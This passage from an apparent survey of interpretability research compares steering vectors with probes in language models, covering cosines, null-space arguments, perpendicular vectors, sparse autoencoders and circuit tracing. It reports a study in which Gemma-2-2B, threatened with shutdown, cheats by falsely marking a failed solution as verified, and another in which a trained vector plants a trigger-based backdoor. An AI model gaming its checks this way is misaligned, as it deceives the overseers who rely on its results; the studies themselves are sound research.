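| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

With the original texts, the sentiment probe seemed to steer nearly as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27–56% better. With matched texts, the probe became much weaker, and the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma. Truthfulness in Gemma showed the opposite pattern, mainly because the mean difference lost two thirds of its effect. The order of the two optima is therefore a solid result, but the mean difference does not always steer better than the probe.

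A simple linear model, in which only the part of a push along δ affects the behavior, explains most of the pattern and roughly accounts for the probe's weakness as a steering vector. Directions at the probe end had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with δ and could be pushed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard for the same side effect, so they should steer weakly. The model's predictions correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured steering curves. They fit worst in Gemma, whose mean difference has a large component that contributes to neither detection nor steering.

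Sadeghi and Becker also transferred steering vectors and probes from one model to another. Using neutral text, they fitted a linear map from model A's activations to model B's, and a second map from B's back to A's. A steering vector is a displacement, so the first map converts it from A to B. A probe scores activations, so using A's probe in B means mapping B's activation back to A and scoring it there. This is equivalent to multiplying the probe by the transpose of the second map. Yao and colleagues pointed out the same difference between steering vectors and probes for changes of coordinates.

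Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the native vector's steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. This is weak evidence that models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The native probes were also close to the maximum AUROC, which makes losses look small, and the maps between models fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text. All twelve cases come from the same three models.

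The two roles separated less clearly for a third concept, "unknown". Steering toward it makes a model say that it doesn't know an answer. On questions where the model's wrong answers were unstable, the mean difference raised such abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and the probe's direction raised them by 32, 28 and 18. Again, a vector's angle predicted its effect poorly. The "unknown" vector transferred from Qwen pointed away from Gemma's own (cosine −0.36), yet it raised abstentions in Gemma by 7 points, compared with 1 point for a random vector with the same side effect.

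### Perfect detection with a cosine of 0.12

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, draw a stronger conclusion from a larger angle between the detecting and steering directions. They compared two behaviors in Gemma 2-2B, a small model with 2,304-dimensional activations. One was formatting, specifically whether the model wraps its JSON output in code-block markers. The other was hallucination, in which the model invents an answer about something that doesn't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia".

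Galeone and colleagues found one direction that both detected and steered the format of answers. They computed it by subtracting the output-layer weights for the code marks from those for an opening brace. The direction separated the two formats, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the marks from every test answer. None of 100 random directions did so.

In a study of hallucination, a probe separated 50 questions about invented things from 50 about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onward. But the detecting and steering directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.12, and the similarity ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. The researchers conclude that detecting a fake and acting on that knowledge are separate computations.

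The 0.12 cosine, however, compares two contrasts between hand-picked output words, not a probe and a mean difference. Galeone and colleagues built the steering direction by adding the output weights for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" and subtracting those for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". The detecting direction contrasted cautious openers such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "Paris". Some words appear in both lists: "I" counts in favor of both directions, while "It" counts toward detection and against steering. The cosine therefore depends partly on which words the researchers chose. The calculation also uses only output weights, which instruction tuning may barely change, so it is unsurprising that the model had almost the same cosine before and after tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200).

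A mean difference computed from the model's activations had a cosine of −0.06 with the steering direction, little more than chance would give. It detected fakes almost perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often instead of more. The researchers note that it seems to have picked up differences in how the prompts were built.

The claim that control failed is also too strong, because adding the hand-picked detecting direction cut invented answers from about 70% to about 40%. In a small test of vectors between the two directions, the unsteered model refused 12 of 20 fakes. It refused 17 with the detecting direction and 16 with the part of the steering direction perpendicular to it. On a harder set, a vector rotated 15 degrees from the detecting direction toward the steering direction raised refusals of plausible-sounding fakes from 13% to 60%. That vector was compared only with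 no steering, so the result can't show that the rotation helped.

Galeone and colleagues reject using the cosine to predict whether a behavior can be steered. When they computed it for format with an independent detector built from activations, it was close to chance there too, although format steers perfectly. The apparent match had come from using one vector as both the detector and the steering direction. Many different directions can also detect the same thing. Their two hallucination detectors both had an AUROC near 1 but a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, so the cosine between detecting and steering directions depends on which detector is used. Llama-3.2-1B, with a cosine of 0.20, refused every fake without steering, while Gemma usually invented an answer.

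A better test is whether the direction that steers a behavior also detects it, because this measures what the direction does. The format direction detected its behavior almost perfectly, but the refusal direction reached an AUROC of only about 0.7. These results cover just two behaviors, and a low AUROC does not rule out a linear concept. In the two-coordinate example, the mean difference is an ideal steering vector for a linear concept, yet its AUROC is only 0.76.

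### Steering when the logit lens finds no answer

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without worked examples in the prompt. To build the antonym vector, for example, Nadaf averaged the model's activations after prompts with 15 correct antonym pairs and subtracted the average after prompts with 15 incorrect pairs. The experiment covered 12 tasks, including plurals, capital cities and first letters, in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

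Nadaf expected steering to fail where the logit lens couldn't find the answer. He counted steering as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%, and the logit lens as successful if, at some layer of the unsteered model, it ranked the right token in its top ten on more than 10% of examples. The 72 combinations of task and model came out as follows:

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
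| Logit lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

In the clearest cases, steering reached 88% accuracy on capital cities in Llama-3.1-8B and 96% on first letters in its instruction-tuned version, while the logit lens never exceeded 6% and 5%, respectively. The function vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, but the lens showed right answers only in layers 28 to 32. Most vectors also made no sense when Nadaf passed them alone through the output layer, and even vectors with over 90% accuracy favored unrelated word fragments. He concludes that a function vector contains an instruction that later layers carry out, rather than a push toward an answer.

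This is partly consistent with the logit-lens survey in the previous section, because that survey's vectors pushed toward particular answers, such as "Asia". A vector for a task can act many layers earlier, and later layers can then compute the word. But the ten cases contradict the survey's broader prediction that adding a mean difference fails wherever the logit lens does.

Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, usually five, but the logit lens was checked only at the very next position. At the final layer, the lens shows the model's own next-token prediction. Yet when Nadaf applied it to steered runs of Llama on first letters, the right token was in the lens's top ten at most 3.5% of the time at any layer, although steering solved 36% of the examples on average. Most likely, the model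 wrote something else before the answer, or wrote the answer as a different token. In Mistral, by contrast, steering raised the lens's success rate from 1% to 92% on one task about the colors of objects.

The logit lens is also a much weaker test for missing information than a trained probe. For each possible answer, it checks only the direction that the output layer uses. A linear probe can use any direction, so its failure rules out far more. In the logit-lens survey, probes succeeded even on early layers where the lens detected nothing. Nadaf acknowledges that early activations may not yet be in a form that the output layer can read. The lens also tests for the answer, but the vector represents the task, so a fairer test would be to train a probe to identify which task the model is performing.

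The conference version of *Steerable but Not Decodable* adds stronger decoders. A tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, recovered the answer in only 1 of 14 cases where steering had worked and the logit lens had failed. A small nonlinear network recovered it in 5 of 10 cases, and no decoder recovered it in the other five. Those five are the best evidence that steering can work where the answer is absent, but each task had at most 95 word pairs, which is little data for training a decoder.

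Cosines were no better at predicting how well a steering vector would transfer between prompt templates. Nadaf tested 4,032 pairs of templates, using a vector built from one template to steer prompts written in the other. The cosine between the two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1% of the variation in accuracy beyond what the task explained.

### Deception, sycophancy and values

It is harder to decide what counts as steering for deception or sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio compared mean differences with logistic-regression probes for deception, high stakes and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). High stakes here means that a conversation concerns a situation where mistakes could do serious harm, and sycophancy means agreeing with a user's false claim. They also varied whether each probe used the last token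 of a text, averaged all the tokens, or learned which ones matter.

Their main steering score measured how steering changed the model's answer when asked whether the behavior was present in a transcript, YES or NO. The transcript did not show the behavior, and the researchers steered only its tokens. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model answered as it would for a transcript that did show the behavior.

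| | Best detector on new kinds of text | AUROC | Best steering direction | Layer for detection | Layers for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, all tokens | 0.72 | Mean difference | 12 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | Logistic regression, all tokens | 0.77 | Mean difference | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | Mean difference, last token | 0.88 | Logistic regression, learned weighting | 19 | 6–10 |

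Deception and high stakes follow the usual pattern, but sycophancy reverses it. This may be because the sycophantic and honest replies shared a template and differed mainly in the final word, so averaging over all tokens diluted the contrast. The only mean difference Bajwa and Poesio tested for steering was this diluted one, not the last-token version, which was the best detector. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a probe steers toward sycophancy better than the best available mean difference.

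For two of the three properties, the best layers for steering came at least nine layers before the best layer for detection. For those two, a cosine at any single layer would compare at least one direction outside the layers where it works best.

Steering that changed the model's judgment of a transcript often left its own writing unchanged. On real conversations about low-stakes matters, the mean difference at double strength scored 1.34, meaning the model judged them as more than fully high-stakes. But when the steered model wrote replies itself, another AI model rated their stakes at 2.4 out of 10, compared with 1.7 without steering. For sycophancy, the mean difference at normal strength moved the model's judgment away from sycophancy (−0.92) but raised the sycophancy rating of its own replies from about 1 to 9.4 and sharply reduced their coherence. "The best steering direction" is therefore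 meaningful only for a specified outcome. The ratings of the model's replies came from 24 replies per setting, and nobody checked them against human ratings.

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, found even smaller cosines. They wanted to make a model emphasize one of four values, such as social justice or factual accuracy, when answering questions about climate. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosines between their probe and steering directions for these values were 0.01 to 0.09, and they call the probe directions "causally inert".

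Their own results contradict this. An AI judge compared steered and unsteered answers from a smaller Llama model and judged which emphasized the target value more. The score was the steered answers' win rate on the target value minus their win rate on the other three values. Probe directions scored 5.8% and steering directions 5.9%. Nearly perpendicular families of vectors can evidently steer about equally well, although both effects were weak here. Steered answers won only about 55% of comparisons on the target value, where 50% would mean no effect.

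The probes and steering vectors come from different contrasts, which also explains the low cosines. Pan and colleagues trained each probe to recognize questions that *involve* a value, but built each steering vector by telling the model to adopt a persona that *holds* it. A question about flood risk in poor districts involves social justice whether or not the person answering it values social justice. The formula for the best probe therefore doesn't predict the angle between the two directions. The steering vectors also had cosines of 0.70 to 0.85 with one another, presumably because adopting any persona changes the activations in a similar way. Correcting for this overlap raised their score from 5.9% to 14.0%.

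### Removing what a probe detects

Two exploratory studies by independent researchers on the forum LessWrong tried taking directions away as well as adding them. One of them is the post, mentioned earlier, that complained about missing ablation tests. Its author gave each direction three jobs: to detect a behavior, to steer it, and to silence it by ablation. The study covered refusal and sycophancy in several small open models and reports that every direction could steer. Silencing was much less reliable:

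| | Ablating the mean difference | Ablating the logistic-regression probe |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Llama-3 | Weakens it | Weakens it |
| Refusal, Gemma-2 | Strengthens it slightly | Weakens it |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3 | Weakens it | No effect |
| Refusal, Mistral-7B | Fails | Fails at 3 of 4 training checkpoints |

For a linear concept, the mean difference should be the better direction to ablate, as it was in the eight-point example. For refusal in Gemma-2, it was the worse one. The author attributes this to the mean difference including something irrelevant that differed between the two sets of prompts, such as their formality or length. Ablating the original mean difference raised refusals by 3 points, but ablating one computed after removing the main direction of within-group variation lowered them by 17 points.

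That repair is plausible, but the author chose the rule for when to apply it using the same data he tested it on. A failed ablation also doesn't prove that the model makes no use of a direction, because later layers may rebuild what the researcher removed. The post's detection results are also inconsistent. It claims an AUROC of at least 0.91 throughout but lists 0.49 for one of the Mistral directions.

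The other study put Gemma-2-2B in a scenario where it had failed a coding test seven times and faced shutdown after an eighth failure. It could cheat by setting a variable that falsely marked the solution as verified, and it cheated 26% of the time. Steering toward "calm and confident" raised this to 44%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 4%. The researcher then trained a probe on the model's responses to predict cheating and subtracted the probe's direction at every token. Cheating hardly changed in five of six tests. In the sixth, it dropped 30 points by one AI judge's scores, but the other judge's scores didn't confirm the drop.

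This is weaker evidence than it appears that the detecting and steering directions differ. The steering vectors represented emotions and the probe represented cheating, so the study never compared two directions for one concept. The emotional effect also wasn't general. When the available cheat was to copy a stored solution, the same "calm and confident" vector cut cheating from 46% to 8%. Probes trained on activations before the response began had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 within familiar versions of the scenario but were close to chance on a version left out of training. They had learned to recognize the versions rather than a general intention to cheat. If the response probe had the same flaw, subtracting its direction would not change cheating even if the model represented cheating along a clean direction.

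## Experiments that look for other vectors with the same effect

If a steering vector works because it matches the model's own representation of a concept, slightly rotated versions of it should also work, but perpendicular vectors should not. Several researchers have looked for perpendicular vectors with the same effect and found them, in one case hundreds. What we can conclude about representation from these vectors depends on how the researchers searched, because a search that can try any vector will almost certainly find one that works.

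### Some direction always works

Let m be any number that measures a behavior, such as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the start of a reply. Because the network is differentiable, m has a gradient g, which lists how fast m changes with each coordinate of the activation h. For a small push along a vector v,

m(h + αv) ≈ m(h) + α(g·v)

Let g be the gradient of a behavioral measure m with respect to the model's activations. Unless g is zero, adding a small positive multiple of it to the activations raises m. Every measurable behavior therefore has a direction that steers toward it, at least for small changes, whether or not the model has a concept of that behavior. For example, some direction makes "clarinet" more likely relative to "Tuesday", but this is no reason to infer that the model has a clarinet-versus-Tuesday feature.

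Many different vectors can have the same first-order effect on m. If the gradient g is (3, 1), then (1, 0), (0, 3) and (2, −3) each raise m by 3. The first two are perpendicular, and (0, 3) must be three times as long as (1, 0) because it is less aligned with g. Averaging m over a thousand prompts doesn't make the vector unique, because the average is still a single number with a single gradient, and many vectors raise it equally.

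The argument does not guarantee anything about strong pushes, new prompts or fluent text. It does imply that some successes are more informative than others. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a typical cosine of only 1/64 with g, so a vector built without looking at the output, such as the mean difference, must be fairly well aligned with g to have much effect. Success is less informative for a vector found by following gradients, because that method chooses the vector for its effect on the output.

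*Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (Makwana, 2026) built steering vectors for Qwen3-1.7B from a few words related to each target behavior. It did this by inverting the Jacobian lens, which uses the network's derivatives to translate an activation into words the model is likely to produce. The vectors worked well for simple behaviors, such as writing in capitals, but were brittle for complex behaviors that a few words could not express.

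### Additions that leave the output unchanged

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turned the first-order argument into a formal result about the whole output. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of all the output logits. Steering with v changes the logits by about αJv. If some other vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

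J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Vectors like v₀ form the null space of J. If J has one, infinitely many steering vectors are indistinguishable by their outputs, and no behavioral test can single out one as the model's own.

The algebra is correct, but in a language model J may have no exact null space, because it has around 50,000 rows, one per word in the vocabulary, and only a few thousand columns, one per dimension of the activation. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this and argue that the *effective* null space is large, meaning that most directions have only a tiny effect. To estimate its size, they counted the directions in which activations varied noticeably over 200 prompts. They found about 60 of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B, and treated the rest as null.

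This count measures how activations vary, but the proposition is about how the output responds. A direction in which activations rarely vary can still change the output when someone pushes along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath list the missing link between the two among their limitations. The sample size also limits the count, because with one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can reveal at most 199 directions of variation. More than 90% of either model's space would therefore look empty even if the network used all of it.

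The null space also depends on the prompt, because J does. Two vectors are equivalent in the paper's sense only if they have the same effect on every prompt, so v₀ must lie in every prompt's null space. Suppose the output is sensitive to only 60 directions on any one prompt. If those directions differ from prompt to prompt, 69 prompts are enough to cover all 4,096 dimensions, leaving no direction that is null for every prompt.

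The claim therefore depends on the experiments. In the main one, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered both models toward five traits, including formality and truthfulness, then steered again after adding a random perpendicular vector to v. They scored the resulting texts with classifiers and compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. They counted anything below 0.2 as equivalent. The average d was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. With 100 test prompts, sampling noise alone would give about 0.11, so adding the random vector had no clear effect on the scores.

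But the added vectors had length 1, while v kept its natural length. If v had length 5, for example, the addition would turn it by only 11 degrees. A random direction is also almost perpendicular to the behavior's gradient, so we should expect adding it to have little effect. The test shows that a steering vector still works with small random errors, but not that a very different vector has the same effect.

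An appendix reports a harder test, in which the perpendicular vector was as long as v. If that vector lay in the null space, adding it would not change the logits. In Llama it moved them 54–84% as far as steering had, and in Qwen 85–105%. Venkatesh and Kurapath still count this as support, because replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the logits further. Geometry explains the difference, because adding a perpendicular vector moves the activation by the length of v, while replacing v with a random vector, which is nearly perpendicular to it, moves the activation by √2 times that length. If the network were equally sensitive in all directions, the first change in the logits would be 1/√2, or 0.71, times the second. In Qwen it was 0.67 to 0.73 times the second.

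Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the mean difference with a vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet the resulting texts differed by a Cohen's d of only 0.19. The researchers regard this as their most striking case of equivalence. But two vectors would also look equivalent if neither had much effect, and the tables of scores can't rule this out because they compare steered texts only with other steered texts. Unsteered text appears only in a plot of scores against steering strength. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the researchers could equally have used the negative of theirs, which in a linear regime would have the opposite effect.

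In a final test on different kinds of prompts, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, far above the researchers' threshold. They attribute this to high variance in the classifiers' scores, but Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation, so more variance should make it smaller.

The proposition applies only when researchers impose no further structure, and added assumptions can restore uniqueness. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes a method that provably identifies steering vectors from pairs of texts that differ in several concepts at once, if the differences are sparse. The proof assumes that the model encodes concepts linearly, so it can't help decide whether a given concept is linear.

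### Eight hundred perpendicular vectors that write code

In 2024, a researcher searched directly for perpendicular vectors with the same effect. He started with a vector of length 7 that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python when added at layer 8. When asked how to build a bomb, the steered model defined a class called "Bomb". He then used gradient descent to find a second vector, perpendicular to the first, that produced nearly the same average activation at layer 16 on that prompt. He repeated the search for more vectors, each perpendicular to all the previous ones.

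The model has 2,048 dimensions, and the search produced 1,558 vectors before the new ones shrank to nothing. Most vectors up to the 800s made the model write code, usually Python, and they worked on other prompts too. Most vectors after about the thousandth made the model either refuse the harmful request or comply with it in plain English.

On average, these vectors can have only a small component along any single "code" direction. If vectors are mutually perpendicular, their squared cosines with any fixed direction add up to at most 1. For 800 vectors, the average squared cosine is therefore at most 1/800, and the average cosine at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. The new vectors worked at a length of about 20, so their average component along the shared direction could be at most about 0.7.

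That might be enough. Some of the new vectors stopped working when the researcher shortened them to length 7, perhaps because the model needed more than the 0.25 units they then supplied. The original vector would need a cosine of only 0.1 with the code direction to supply 0.7 units.

Averaging the vectors tests this explanation. Averaging 20 vectors keeps their mean component along the shared direction but reduces the length from 20 to 4.5, because the perpendicular parts partly cancel. If the shared component were enough by itself, the average should still make the model produce code, but the model refused. After a commenter pointed out how short the average was, the researcher scaled it back up, and the model did produce code. But scaling up also multiplied the shared component by 4.5, to as much as 3.2 units if it had started at 0.7. So the vectors probably do share a component that matters,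 but the amount in each one isn't enough by itself. The rest of the vector must also contribute, which a purely linear account doesn't allow.

Another commenter argued that the result was unsurprising because the layers in between are nonlinear and can turn perpendicular inputs into nearly parallel outputs. He steered with different coding vectors on a harmless question about feeding a cat and found that they produced very similar activations at layer 16, while random vectors did not. This similarity is partly a result of the search, which selected vectors for producing the same layer-16 activations, but the fact that it carried over to a new prompt is informative.

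Convergence explains how so many vectors can have the same effect, but not whether the model uses their directions when it writes code normally. The vectors had to be nearly three times as long as the original, which is a reason to doubt that it does. The researcher suggested recording the model's activations while it writes code normally and checking whether any of the 800 directions are strongly present. If a direction appears only when someone adds it, it can be used to control the model but is unlikely to be how the model represents code.

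### One vector for four tasks

In the code experiment, different vectors produced the same behavior. Hewitt used gradient descent to show that a single direction can also produce several behaviors. He trained one vector to steer toward a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. At each strength, the vector selectively produced the intended task. In a second experiment, he trained two vectors that steered toward different tasks, but whose sum steered toward an unrelated third task.

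Neither result could occur if the first-order formula held at these strengths. Under that formula, doubling α doubles the vector's effect on every behavior, so a vector can't switch from one task to another as it grows. The effect of adding several vectors together would also equal the sum of their separate effects. Hewitt's vectors evidently push activations far enough for the network's nonlinearity to dominate. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove their proposition only for the linear approximation, so their proof doesn't cover steering at these strengths.

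The experiments show that a steering vector doesn't always represent a single concept whose intensity is the vector's length. A researcher who tested Hewitt's first vector at only one strength would see it steer selectively toward one task and might name the direction after that task, while a researcher who used a different strength would name it after something else.

It is less clear what these experiments show about features the model learned for itself. Gradient descent adjusted thousands of numbers to meet four requirements, so its success shows that the network *can* respond in this way, but ordinary text may never push activations in that direction. Hewitt anticipates and rejects the objection that his vectors are unnatural. He points out that trained vectors steer better than mean differences and damage the text less, and that an average of high-dimensional activations is itself an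 odd object. He invites critics to define naturalness in a way that excludes his vectors and to defend that definition.

Such a definition would have to use something other than steering. It could reasonably require that the concept also be readable and removable along the direction in ordinary, unsteered text. By that standard, Hewitt's results show that we can't infer a feature from a vector that works, but they leave open how many features are linear. He allows that some directions may be truly linear, but objects that safety researchers build on linearity as if it held for all of them.

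Training on the same task does not reliably produce the same vector. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained vectors that taught Gemma 3 12B what a codename stood for. For example, the vector for a random string such as "abcdef" might let the model describe a function that divides by four. The mean difference between the real function and the codename also worked well in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with it. Five training runs that differed only in their random seed also produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another.

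Stricter requirements narrow the search but still don't lead to a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained refusal directions to meet three requirements: adding the direction had to make the model refuse harmless requests, ablating it had to make the model answer harmful ones, and ablating it had to leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. The resulting directions had fewer side effects than the mean difference. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, ablating them lowered the score about 40% less on average.

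Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for several perpendicular directions b₁, b₂, … such that every combination with nonnegative weights also controlled refusal. They call the resulting region a concept cone and found such cones in several dimensions. A cone doesn't by itself rule out one underlying direction, because three perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.58 with the direction midway between them. That is far more than the 800 code vectors could each have with a single direction. Searches for whole subspaces, as in experiments that swap activations between runs, leave even more room for such overlap.

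Perpendicular directions can still interact, because later layers may turn a change along one into a change along the other. The researchers therefore added a condition they call representational independence, which requires that intervening on one direction leave the other unaffected through the layers. Several refusal directions passed this test too. This is better evidence of multiple mechanisms than a low cosine similarity is, but steering still guided the search, because the training targets were text the model produced while being steered with the mean difference.

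### Looking for the concept in a sparse autoencoder

Another way to judge a working vector is to check whether it contains a feature already associated with its concept. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) does this with sparse autoencoder features. If a vector for weddings encodes the concept of weddings, decomposing it into these features should rank a wedding feature near the top more often than expected by chance.

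Shukla tested 950 concepts with four steering methods at five layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. The matching feature ranked in the top 20 for at most about 4 of the 950 concepts (0.4%). With a dictionary of 16,000 features, a random ranking would put the right one in the top 20 about 0.1% of the time. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance after correction for multiple tests.

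Vectors computed directly from activations aligned mostly with the dictionary's features for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behavior and were nearly perpendicular to the concepts' features. Shukla proposes a protocol called Structural Specificity Testing, which requires a vector to match concept-specific features more often than calibrated null baselines do. Safety audits use comparison vectors in a similar way, but Shukla tests a vector's content as well as its effect.

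A failure to match could also be the autoencoder's fault. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, passed a corrigibility vector through an autoencoder for the same model, and then passed through a vector of zeros. The results were almost identical:

| Corrigibility vector: feature | Activation | Zero vector: feature | Activation |
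|---|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.0 | 4888 | 89.1 |
| 15603 | 36.3 | 15603 | 35.9 |
| 12695 | 22.6 | 7589 | 19.8 |
| 7589 | 18.9 | 15471 | 11.8 |
| 2350 | 11.4 | 2350 | 10.7 |

An autoencoder adds a constant bias to each feature's score before determining whether the feature is active. The biases offset components that all ordinary activations share. Subtraction removes those components from a mean difference, so the biases dominate the result, and scaling the vector up does not restore the missing components.

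Autoencoders also allow only positive coefficients, while a steering vector may work partly by suppressing features. Of the features active on either set of training prompts for corrigibility, 51% were more active on the prompts without it. The autoencoder gives those features a coefficient of zero and can wrongly mark other features as active in their place. For example, one suppressed feature had a cosine of −0.82 with a feature that rarely responded to either set of prompts, and the decomposition marked this second feature as active.

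Measuring the angle between a vector and each dictionary direction avoids the bias problem, so Shukla's finding that trained vectors are nearly perpendicular to the concepts' features is harder to dismiss. But the comparison still depends on the dictionary containing the right direction. On *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that supplied many of Shukla's concepts, simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders at both steering and detecting concepts, which is a reason to doubt that it does. If a feature labeled "weddings" is a mediocre detector of weddings, there is no particular reason to expect a good wedding vector to contain it. Shukla's result is therefore evidence against the claim that steering vectors and autoencoders find the same features, but it doesn't settle whose features are closer to the model's own.

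### Different vectors acting through the same components

Researchers can avoid the choice of dictionary by following a vector's effect through the network. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) did this for refusal in *What Drives Representation Steering?*. They computed one vector as a mean difference and trained two others, one to predict example responses and the other to prefer responses with the desired behavior over those without it. All three acted at the same layer, but their pairwise cosines were only 0.10 to 0.42 (angles of 65 to 84 degrees).

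To trace each vector, Cheng and colleagues ran the model on the same text with and without steering. They treated the network as a graph whose connections carry one component's output to another's input. For each connection, they estimated how much setting it to its steered value would shift the next word toward the steered response. They then grouped the most important connections into a circuit and tested it by steering the model while holding every other connection at its unsteered value.

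About 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the steering effect. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, where all three vectors were compared, the circuits overlapped by about 90%, measured as a share of the smaller circuit. The circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of another. A random circuit twice as large recovered less than 10%.

The researchers also asked what the vectors do to attention. An attention head computes scores that determine which earlier tokens it reads, and values that determine what it copies from them. Using the mean difference, they blocked steering's influence on one part of the network at a time, in these two models and Qwen 3 8B:

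| What they blocked | Average loss of steering performance |
|---|---|
| All influence on attention scores | 9% |
| All influence on attention values | 64% |
| The vector's direct influence on attention values | 47% |
| The vector's direct influence on the feed-forward layers | 45% |

Refusal vectors mostly change what attention heads copy and have little effect on which tokens the heads attend to. When Cheng and colleagues passed a vector through individual heads' value calculations and then applied the logit lens, words such as "forbidding" and "never" appeared. This happened even for one trained vector that had produced what looked like nonsense when they applied the lens to it directly.

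This is the best evidence so far that vectors with low cosine similarity can be versions of the same intervention. It also helps explain the 800 code vectors, since different inputs at one layer can act through the same components in later layers. But the study did not include steering vectors for unrelated behaviors. If a vector for formality or French used 90% of the same connections, the circuit would be a general route from that layer to the output, and we would learn little about refusal from it. Cheng and colleagues also traced how steering changes refusal, which may not be how refusal arises in the unsteered model.

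They also report that they could set 85–96% of a vector's coordinates to zero and keep most of its effect, and that the remaining coordinates overlapped across the three vectors far more than chance would predict. However, they chose which coordinates to keep by the average gradient of the output, which depends largely on the model, so even vectors with little in common could end up with many of the same coordinates.

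Some steering vectors change attention scores. Wang and colleagues trained one to give Gemma a backdoor, so that the model chose risky options when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe ones otherwise. They added the same vector at the last token whether or not the trigger was present, yet it produced the conditional behavior almost perfectly on new examples of the training task. Attention scores depend partly on queries, and the backdoor stopped working when they restored the last token's unsteered queries in every layer. They tentatively suggest that the vector makes the last token attend to the trigger when it is present, and that the trigger's values already happen to point toward risk. If so, the vector connects the model's existing representations of the trigger and risk, rather than representing either one itself.

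## Experiments that swap part of a model's internal state

Steering can create an activation that no text would produce. In activation patching, the researcher instead copies all or part of an activation from the model's run on another input. Patching a whole activation is usually much better evidence about what the model represents, because the model itself produced the copied values. But to isolate a single concept, researchers have to copy only part of an activation. When they use gradient descent to choose that part, a swap can succeed for the same reason that a trained steering vector can, which is that the search optimizes for the output regardless of how the network produces it.

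### From whole activations to learned directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses famous landmarks to explain activation patching. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation at one place in the network, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" but substitutes the stored activation at the same place. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", something at that place matters for recalling where landmarks are.

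A whole activation carries everything that differs between the two inputs, so this swap can't isolate one concept. Subspace patching copies only the component along a chosen direction v of length 1. If h is the original activation and h′ is the activation from the other input, the patched activation is

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

This amounts to steering with v, except that the two inputs determine the strength.

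Distributed alignment search learns v, or several such directions, by gradient descent. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the model might be following, with a variable for the concept. The algorithm predicts what the model should output if that variable took its value from another input and everything else stayed the same. The search then rotates the activation space until swapping a few of the rotated coordinates makes the model produce those outputs. The model's weights stay fixed. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new input pairs on which the model gives the predicted output after the swap.

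### How two inert coordinates can produce an effect

Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction can pass this test even if the model does not use it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, which they call disconnected, is 1 for one kind of input and −1 for the other, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second, which is dormant, is 0 for every input, but changing it would change the output.

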